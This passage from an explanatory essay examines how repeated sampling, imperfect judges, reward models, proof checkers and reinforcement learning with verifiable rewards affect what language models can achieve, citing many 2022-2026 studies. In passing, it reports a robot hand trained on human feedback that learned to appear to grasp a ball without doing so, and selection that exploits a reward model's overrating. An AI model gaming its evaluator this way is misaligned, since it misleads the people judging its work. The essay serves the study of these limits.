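Training on the selected outputs changes the network as well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do this for one problem at a time, with 50 rounds of 512 samples from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. After each round, training makes the highest-scoring outputs more likely. They choose which earlier solutions to build on with a formula like the one in AlphaGo's search, but use the best result found from each solution instead of the average, because they need only one excellent answer. In a contest to write fast code for graphics chips,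 the whole distribution of scores moved upwards over the 50 rounds, and the best programs eventually ran faster than the best human entry.

Such training does not always beat plain sampling. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) compared the two with equal computing budgets on a small set of programming tasks. Best-of-n with 16 samples succeeded 99.9% of the time. The trained model succeeded 30.6% of the time, less than the 53.3% that the original model achieved with a single sample. Because the original model already succeeded on about half its attempts, training could add little and risked making it much worse.

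## How good must the judge be?

Drawing more samples adds candidates, but the user still has to find the good ones. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models nearly always had the right answer, but the majority vote sometimes missed it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this kind of shortfall the generation-verification gap, meaning the difference between coverage and the success rate after selection. A good judge can narrow this gap by recognising correct answers that are too rare to win a vote, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out. Judges differ in what they can recognise and in the mistakes they let through.

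| Judge | What it can recognise | How a bad answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | The statement doesn't mean what people think it means |
| Timer | How fast a program runs | The program is fast but wrong, or fast only on the inputs tried |
| Test suite | Whether a program gives the right output on chosen inputs | The program fails on other inputs |
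| Learned reward model | Whether an answer resembles those people preferred | The answer has the usual features of a good one but is bad |
| Person | Whether an answer holds up under study | The flaw is subtle, or shows only later |

### One right answer in a thousand

Suppose a model gives a correct answer once in 1,000 samples, and the judge accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 samples, about 100 are correct and pass. About 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones also pass, so about ten of every eleven accepted answers are wrong. Drawing a million samples would give ten times as many accepted answers of both kinds, and the user would be no better at telling them apart.

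In general, let $p$ be the share of samples that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses judges in these terms. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

The number of samples does not appear in the formula, but the judge must be more accurate when right answers are rarer. If $p$ is one in 1,000, an accepted answer has an even chance of being right only if the judge wrongly accepts no more than about one in 1,000 bad answers. For a 99% chance, the limit is about one in 100,000.

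Wrong rejections do much less harm than wrong acceptances. If a judge rejected 90% of correct answers but never accepted a wrong one, the user would need ten times as many samples but could trust any answer that passed.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another judge with a 1% error rate would then leave only about ten of the 999 wrong answers alongside the 100 correct ones. But judges often miss the same errors, especially when they are copies of one model. For *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), an AI judge voted eight times on each proof, and people then graded a sample of 600. They found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that had passed all eight votes. Even if each vote missed a third of the flawed proofs, eight independent votes would all miss only about one in 6,500 of them. More thorough checking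 also has limits. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used one program to flag possible errors in ever smaller pieces of a solution and another to confirm them. The number of errors caught rose at first, then levelled off.

AI judges can still be very useful when correct answers are fairly common. In tests of *QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open problems, the AI judge accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts accepted all 17. If the other 197 were wrong, the judge's false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, most accepted proofs would be correct when one candidate in 13 is correct, but most would be wrong if only one in 1,000 were.

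### Test suites

The most direct evidence on imperfect judges comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each task's original tests as the judge, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to write a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

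Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. This limits how much weak models can gain from repeated sampling. With unlimited samples, a user can eventually get a program that passes, but the chance that it is correct equals the fraction of the model's passing programs that are correct. For several models, that fraction was lower than the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling would have let them catch up. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

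*Variation in Verification* (2025) paired small and large Gemma2 models with the same judge. The small models came close to the largest on easier problems but not on hard ones.

Drawing more samples can even increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong across a set of problems. Suppose a user has the one-in-1,000 problem above and an easy problem, on which half the samples are correct and the judge makes no mistakes. If the user draws one sample for each, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong. If the user keeps drawing until both problems have an accepted answer, about 45% are wrong, because half the accepted answers now come from the hard problem. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the false-positive rate rose as they allowed more attempts.

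They then calculated how many attempts would be worthwhile if a correct program earned one point and a faulty one that passed lost several. With a four-point penalty, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, even if computing was free. At a high enough penalty, it was zero. The false-positive rate rose more slowly for some model families than others, and the researchers could not explain why. These are old models and simple tasks, so the exact numbers will not carry over to current systems, but the limit on useful attempts applies to any judge that accepts some wrong answers.

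### Learned reward models

When a judge gives scores, best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring answer, so it favours answers that the judge overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead to provide the "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, used these to pick the best of $n$ answers, and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

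They measured the amount of selection by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the prior, which for best-of-n is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d$ as the square root of this, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. The score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ as an illustration. The gold score is 0.83 when $n$ is 10, peaks at 1 when $n$ is about 150, and drops to 0.66 when $n$ is 60,000. The judge's own score for the chosen answer keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

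Random errors alone would not cause this decline. If a judge's errors are normally distributed, unrelated to quality and as variable as quality itself, the sample it picks from 1,000 is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality, instead of the 3.2 a perfect judge would achieve. A perfect judge could reach 2.3 with about 55 samples, but the imperfect judge's picks would still improve with more samples. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to selection producing answers unlike those the judge was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

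Larger judges were more reliable, as were judges trained on more data. Making the generator larger barely changed the gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much data the judge needs. They consider answers whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a user who has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the average gain from selection is at most

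$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2qM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the prior, and $q$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the current question. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. So however many samples the user draws, the best available choice is one of the relevant answers among those $2M$.

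The limit rises slowly. With $q$ at one, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises it by only 38%. Real reward models can generalise to answers that nobody has compared, but their gains followed a similar pattern. Aouad and colleagues trained judges on up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a much larger reward model in place of people. A formula of the same form explained at least 97% of the variation in the results. For best-of-n, $K$ grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$, so the number of samples worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the judge.

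### Proof checkers

A proof checker avoids most of these problems because it tests every step against fixed rules. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* why this matters for open problems. Some require finding an object, such as a graph with certain properties, that is hard to find but easy to check by computer. Most require a proof of a general statement, which people usually have to check by reading it. If someone writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check the proof too.

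Even these programs can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's official checker accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that a slightly outdated version of an independent checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report. By October they were distributing four additional checkers with Lean, including one with a formal proof of its consistency, as de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

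A more common weakness is that the checker certifies only the formal statement, which may differ from the one people care about. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The post also examines the Lean files that OpenAI released with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the file did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

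Careful people make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 published theorems. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of these versions. A long search makes such mistakes more harmful, because it may find a proof of the mistaken statement when the intended theorem is much harder to prove.

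Formal proofs still leave people with far less to read. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs were 379 times as long as the statements, and people needed to read only the statements. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written for them, and checking those definitions takes someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

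### Do human judges restore the cap?

If a person must approve every answer, selection can't yield anything better than people can recognise. This arguably brings back the imitation cap.

However, a judge can often recognize much better solutions than it could produce. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the expected answer. According to Kallel and El Louadi, five mathematicians published a shortened version of the argument, which they had verified, on the day of the announcement. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial maps meeting a certain condition can always be reversed. A reader can confirm a counterexample by checking the condition and then finding two inputs that give the same output.

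People sometimes accept wrong answers, and AI answers can be hard to judge. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of one mathematician's work with AI, warns that a subtly wrong argument looks exactly like a right one. The author checked claims against independently known results before building on them.

*First Proof* is a test using ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. People chose some of OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* as the best of a few attempts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts judged about five of the ten problems correctly solved.

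Human judges also have little time. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against mass-produced proofs, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that human attention is too scarce to sort good results from a flood of papers. AI screening reduces the amount people have to check. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study that used AI screening and expert review to narrow 700 Erdős problems listed as open to 13 that the researchers classed as addressed. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, so people still had to establish what was new.

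The argument that people can recognise what they cannot produce works best when they have everything they need to judge an answer at once. A proof's validity depends only on what is written down, whereas the success of a haulage firm's five-year plan depends on hundreds of interacting decisions and on how customers and competitors respond. A manager may find each step sensible and still miss that the plan fails as a whole.

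People can misjudge even short tasks. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

In Go, a judge can avoid this problem by waiting for the outcome. A human judge might well have rejected AlphaGo's move 37, but the result of the game was known within hours. A haulage firm cannot run a thousand five-year plans to the end and keep the best, so it has to choose by early signs. The more plans it compares this way, the more likely it is to pick one that only starts well.

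In matters of taste, there may never be an outcome to check a judgment against. People can pick a tune they like better than any human composer's, but they would probably choose something familiar over a style that takes years to appreciate. Mathematicians also need taste, to decide which results matter. Bloom, who chose the problems for *FrontierMath Erdős*, calls the selection personal and subjective. A proof checker can confirm that the Jacobian counterexample is correct, but it can't assess how much the result matters. The counterexample is in three dimensions, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

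## Does reinforcement learning reach answers that sampling the base model would not?

The achievements of the strongest current models are hard to interpret because these models have had a lot of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards outputs that pass an automatic check. RLVR may only increase the frequency of answers that the base model would have produced anyway in a feasible number of samples. In that case, a trained model's discoveries are also evidence of what selecting from the base model can achieve. If RLVR instead gives the model new abilities, its discoveries are mostly evidence about the training.

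### How the training works

Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, say eight, and a program gives each answer a reward of one if it is right and zero if it is wrong. The reward $r_i$ of each answer is then compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in eight is right, its $A_i is 2.6 and each wrong answer's is −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on the problems where a new ability would help most.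 If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight contains a right answer.

In theory, training could still make very rare answers common. If training penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, the ideal result multiplies the odds of success on every problem by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This is about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 tries would then be solved 69% of the time, and one that it solves once in ten billion tries would be solved once in 450,000. No problem would become harder. Real training can do worse because it works from small groups of samples, or better because what a model learns from one problem may help it with another.

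### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and tested on six problem sets ranging from school exercises to the AIME. They drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem.

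The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples and then usually went ahead. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 samples. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Programming tasks and problems with pictures gave similar results, although most of those models had other training before RLVR.

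Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 sample | Training problems, 256 samples | New problems, 1 sample | New problems, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

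After training step 150, the model kept improving on its training problems but improved little on new ones, and the number of new problems it could solve in 256 tries fell. Its outputs also became less varied. Raising its temperature until they were as varied as the base model's reversed only part of the decline in problems solved.

The base model doesn't always score higher, though. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training algorithms, three of the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on the new problems at 256 samples. On MATH500, all six did, by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

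They also looked for new reasoning in the trained model's answers by measuring how likely the base model was to produce them. These answers were about as likely as the base model's own more likely answers, which suggests that the base model could have written them, but the check covered only two problems. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method known as distillation, beat its base model at every number of samples.

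### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared the models' coverage question by question, because two models can solve the same number of problems without solving the same ones. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question for most of the mathematics, and between 1,024 and 16,384 for other subjects.

The study's main test case was ProRL, an Nvidia recipe designed to keep a model exploring during long training runs. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793. Four of the researchers who created ProRL co-authored the study.

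Losses outnumbered gains for all eight trained models. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, such as 16 gains and 23 losses for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model. If a model solves a question once in several thousand tries, whether it does so during the test is a matter of chance. But chance should produce gains about as often as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains and 175 losses.

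ProRL's effect varied a lot between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, it raised single-sample accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model reached 100% with 2,048 samples. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one sample and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 samples ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of samples tried.

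In a separate test, Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen base model on the same problems in two ways, with RLVR and with worked solutions. RLVR reduced coverage, the number of problems solved in 256 tries, on four of six benchmarks, while training on worked solutions reduced it on none. On Minerva, RLVR led with one sample, by 41% to 36%, but with 256 samples it solved 55%, compared with 67% for worked solutions and 63% for the base model. Further training therefore does not always reduce coverage.

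### Are the extra successes lucky guesses?

Wu and colleagues report that on the 2024 AIME, with 8,192 samples per problem, ProRL's starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 25 (83.3%). However, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 99.97% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 8,192 tries, and would probably get all 30, more than either model did.

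Lucky guesses may also favour the base model. Wu and colleagues found that RLVR made models' final answers less varied, and a model that repeats the same few answers has fewer chances to guess the right one. They acknowledge that checking only final answers can distort results when the number of samples is large. The AIME result at 8,192 samples is therefore weak evidence about reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the models' reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model got 25 questions right in fewer than 5% of its samples. At least one sample had sound reasoning for 24 of those questions, compared with 23 of the trained model's 25 such questions. On the AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six rarely solved problems that the researchers could judge clearly, and the trained model for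 four of six. They also removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the base model still caught up with the trained model on the remaining 18.

Judging the reasoning by reading the solutions is also difficult. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one of them, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 where it should have 905. The method in its final attempt is sound, but it gets the right answer partly by luck, because the two mistakes cancel out.

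Programming results are better evidence than AIME results with thousands of samples that ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, because working programs are so hard to guess. On about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, the model solved 23 before RLVR and 20 afterwards, only one of which it had not solved before. The question isn't settled, however. Cai and colleagues cite other studies whose conclusions were more favourable to RLVR after grading the reasoning as well as the answer.

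### Can sharpening replace the training?

If RLVR only makes likely answers likelier, it might be possible to get the same benefit without a judge. Karan and Du tried to do this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole outputs from the distribution

$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha$$

They set $\alpha$ to 4, the equivalent of a temperature of 0.25 applied to whole outputs instead of single tokens. Nobody can calculate this distribution directly, because it would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Power sampling approximates it by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then the program picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. In the simplest version, where the model rewrites by ordinary sampling and the length stays the same, the program accepts the new text $x'$ in place of the old text $x$ with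 probability

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right)$$

The procedure always accepts a rewrite that is more probable than the current text, and accepts one that is half as probable one time in eight. After ten rewriting attempts, the model moves to the next block. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show how closely this is related to reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward for an output is the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives it. The ideal end point of training is then

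$$p(x)\,e^{\ln p(x)/\beta} = p(x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

before rescaling, which is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. Power sampling therefore aims for the result of reinforcement learning in which nobody ever checks whether an answer is right. Comparing it with RLVR gives some idea of how much the checking adds.

Karan and Du's results suggested that reinforcement learning adds little to what sampling the base model can reach. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On the HumanEval programming tasks, power sampling scored 57.3% and RLVR 53.7%, although the RLVR had used only mathematics problems. But lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%, so power sampling itself contributed less than a quarter of its gain over ordinary sampling.

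In October 2026 two papers questioned these results. Talwar and colleagues found that power samplers don't come close to their target distribution. Karan and Du's version tends to get stuck on one probable text and reject nearly every alternative. Another version develops 64 texts in parallel, but most soon become so improbable compared with the most probable ones that only about eight still count. Talwar and colleagues got almost the same benefit from a much cruder method. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable of 16 unfinished texts and copies them. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for the parallel power sampler.

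Training models to match the power distribution more accurately made the base model collapse into very short answers, since short texts are more probable than long ones. The version of Qwen already trained as an assistant did benefit, reaching 78.4% on MATH500, the best result of any method tried with it. Sharpening a model's outputs can clearly help, but the earlier method's success did not come from reproducing the power distribution faithfully.

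### Borrowing a few tokens

In the other October paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on harder problems. They removed 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training data, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR, and compared several ways of getting the same improvement from the base model.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
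| Base model, temperature 0.6 | 71.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Base model, temperature 0 | 71.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 73.5% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Base model, some tokens borrowed | 85.3% | 23.1% | 21.0% |
| Trained model | 84.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Power sampling helped a little on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. With a larger Qwen model, it did worse on the AIME than either temperature setting. It also increased the share of AIME responses that never reached an answer from 12% to 22%, so it may work poorly on long solutions.

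Zhang and colleagues got the "borrowed" results by running both models at every step. They sampled from the base model unless the two models disagreed on the most likely next token, in which case they used the trained model's choice. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, but over 120 AIME problems they recovered 90.5% of the trained model's advantage over the base model.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The researchers couldn't recover the rest by imitating the trained model's habits. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy by more than half. The gain depended on which tokens the trained model chose and where it chose them.

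These responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices. The base model would have given each of them a probability of at most one half, since it gave another token a higher probability. Its chance of making all 250 by itself is below one in $10^{74}$. Its chance of reaching the right answer is higher than that, because most of the choices only changed the wording and many other sets of choices would have led to the same answer.

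A more direct test is to give the base model more attempts and count the problems it solves. With 256 samples, it solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Together, the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model alone but not clearly more than the base model alone. This shows that the trained model's choices can be useful without the usual loss of variety, though Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't show that RLVR creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

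### Learning to combine skills

Reinforcement learning might add an ability by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. Qu describes an experiment in which Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models to apply two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately but never showed them $f(g(x))$. The models learned the combination through reinforcement learning and could then use what they had learned in new settings.

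According to Qu, whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the model can already do. Qu distinguishes three situations, or regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model already produces complete solutions from time to time, and training makes them frequent.
- **Composition-limited:** the model can carry out every step but rarely or never puts the steps together.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks at least one of the steps, and probably needs to learn it from examples first.

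To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu prepared three small models differently, then trained them all the same way with GRPO. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved at least once in 64 samples, before and after GRPO.

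| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Three models had mastered F and G separately, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. The third, Gemma, did learn. It had solved none of the test problems beforehand, but when Qu checked the training problems, Gemma had solved six out of 2,000 at least once in 64 tries. These few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. A hundred examples combining F and G were enough for the other two.

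Where reinforcement learning worked in these experiments, it often did more than reduce the number of samples needed. Before training, Gemma solved none of the 150 test problems with 64 samples each, or 9,600 attempts in total. After training, it solved almost half of them with a single sample each. Drawing many more samples from the untrained model might have found some of those solutions, but training moved them from outside the model's effective support to well inside it. The task is simple, which makes this effect easy to see but leaves it uncertain how often the same thing happens with real mathematics.

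### Extending the boundary with a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to extend what models can solve on real mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per training problem to find those that were barely solvable or just out of reach. A teacher model wrote detailed solutions to 20 of these, and the researchers trained the model on them before running GRPO on a suitable mix of problems. The solutions were meant to give GRPO some successes to build on, much like Qu's combined examples.

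They applied this to five models with seven or eight billion parameters. The share of test problems the models solved in 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before the training, the five models failed on a combined 538 problems. Afterwards, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had previously solved, which left 350 failures. The net change is a fairer measure than the 226, because the models would probably have solved some of those problems in a second round of sampling without any training.

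Cai and colleagues' result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning adds abilities, because distillation from a teacher extends what a model can solve even without reinforcement learning. Their main comparison has no version trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it can't separate the effect of distillation from that of reinforcement learning.

The other problem is that the untrained models did surprisingly badly. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems with 256 samples per problem, while Zhang and colleagues got 20% from its base version with one sample. Qwen2.5-7B solved 40% with 256 samples in Cai and colleagues' tests, but 77% with up to 1,024 in Yue and colleagues' tests. If the prompts or other settings held the untrained models back, some of the gain from training may have come from learning to work within those settings.

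### How far do these results apply?

The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and many had fewer than ten billion. The training runs were also short by the standards of the leading companies, often a few hundred steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond its base. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without human games, so reinforcement learning does not inherently depend on a human prior. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is different because there are so many possible texts that a model needs its prior to find anything worth rewarding, and the prior then determines most of what it generates.

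The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how the model was trained beforehand. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to partly trained base models and improved their results both with one sample and with many. When they trained the models on worked examples first, as developers commonly do, reinforcement learning tended only to make the models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

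Several of the "base models" in this debate had already learned from another AI system's reasoning. ProRL began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. That starting model covers nearly everything ProRL can do, which is evidence about ProRL's training but not about what a model could learn from people alone. The Qwen2.5 and Llama base models that Yue and colleagues used for mathematics are better evidence, though their training data may have included some machine-written text.

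Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for the strongest current models, because companies rarely release the base models. When one of these models solves a famous problem, outsiders can't tell whether its base model would have solved it within a thousand samples or would have needed more samples than anyone could draw.

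## Have selected programs beaten the best human programs?

Programs are easier to judge than most things people write because a computer can run them, check their output and time them. For speed, the obvious human record is the fastest program anyone has submitted for the same task. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan et al., 2023) compared a model's best programs with that record, and the model came out very slightly ahead.

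### Learning from people's improvements

On contest websites, programmers often submit a working program and later replace it with a faster one. Shypula and colleagues collected pairs of C++ programs in which the same person had cut the running time by more than 10%. They used 77,967 pairs from 1,474 problems for training and 978 pairs from 41 other problems for testing. In each test, the model received the slower program and had to write a faster one that did the same job. For example, the slower program might add the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop, when the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the answer in one step.

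Timing a program on an ordinary computer is unreliable, because whatever else the machine is doing affects the result. When Shypula and colleagues timed 500 programs against exact copies of themselves, the copies appeared to run 1.12 times as fast on average, and the luckiest 5% appeared to run 1.91 times as fast. Selection makes this problem worse, because someone who timed 40 identical copies and kept the fastest would have an 87% chance of mistaking a result from that luckiest 5% for an improvement. The researchers therefore timed everything on gem5, a simulated processor on which the same program always takes the same time.

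For each test program, they drew several samples and kept the fastest one that passed every test. If none was both correct and faster, they counted the speedup as 1, since a user could keep the original. They also tried two additions to ordinary training:

- **Performance tags:** each training example carried a score from 1 to 10 for how close the faster program came to the best known for its problem. At test time, the researchers asked for a 10.
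- **Synthetic data:** GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, invented new programs, and a version already trained on the human pairs sped them up. The researchers kept 1,485 pairs in which the new program was at least five times faster.

The programmers' own improvements in the test set averaged 3.66×.

| Model | One sample | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted to reason first | 1.25× | 1.60× |
| GPT-4, shown four similar human improvements | 2.53× | 3.93× |
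| Code Llama 13B, trained on all the human pairs | 1.52× | 2.71× |
| Code Llama 13B, with performance tags | 2.95× | 5.65× |
| GPT-3.5, trained on 4,085 of the best human pairs | 2.70× | 6.74× |
| GPT-3.5, with synthetic data as well | 3.02× | 6.86× |

No model matched the programmers with a single sample, but four of these six did with eight. The tagged Code Llama result is the clearest evidence about human data, because that model had no training as an assistant and every pair it learned from was a person's own edit.

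The human average of 3.66× includes only successful improvements, while the models' averages include their failures, so the two are not quite comparable. A single sample from the best GPT-3.5 model was correct and at least 10% faster 45.5% of the time. The model's overall average was 3.02×, so those successes must have averaged about 5.4×. This suggests that the model tended to beat the programmers when it succeeded, though it may have succeeded mostly on programs that were easy to speed up.

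With eight samples, the success rate rose to 87.6% and the average speedup among successful programs rose to about 7.7×. Roughly half of the total gain came from selecting a program that succeeded at all, and the other half from selecting a faster one.

### Forty samples against the record

To compare with the fastest human programs, Shypula and colleagues drew 40 samples for each of 978 starting programs. This produced 39,129 generations, or about 950 for each of the 41 problems. The fastest generations gave an average speedup of 9.64×, compared with 9.56× for the fastest of 118,841 accepted human submissions.

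The model's total includes its failed attempts, so the fair human total is 197,921, which also counts programs that were wrong or too slow. If both sides had drawn from the same distribution, the $n/(n+N)$ result would give the model about a 17% chance of holding the record on a typical problem. To match the contestants with a fifth as many attempts, the model would need to be about five times as likely as a contestant to write a record-breaking program on any one try. Taken at face value, this means the model's distribution was already better than the human one, at least for speed.

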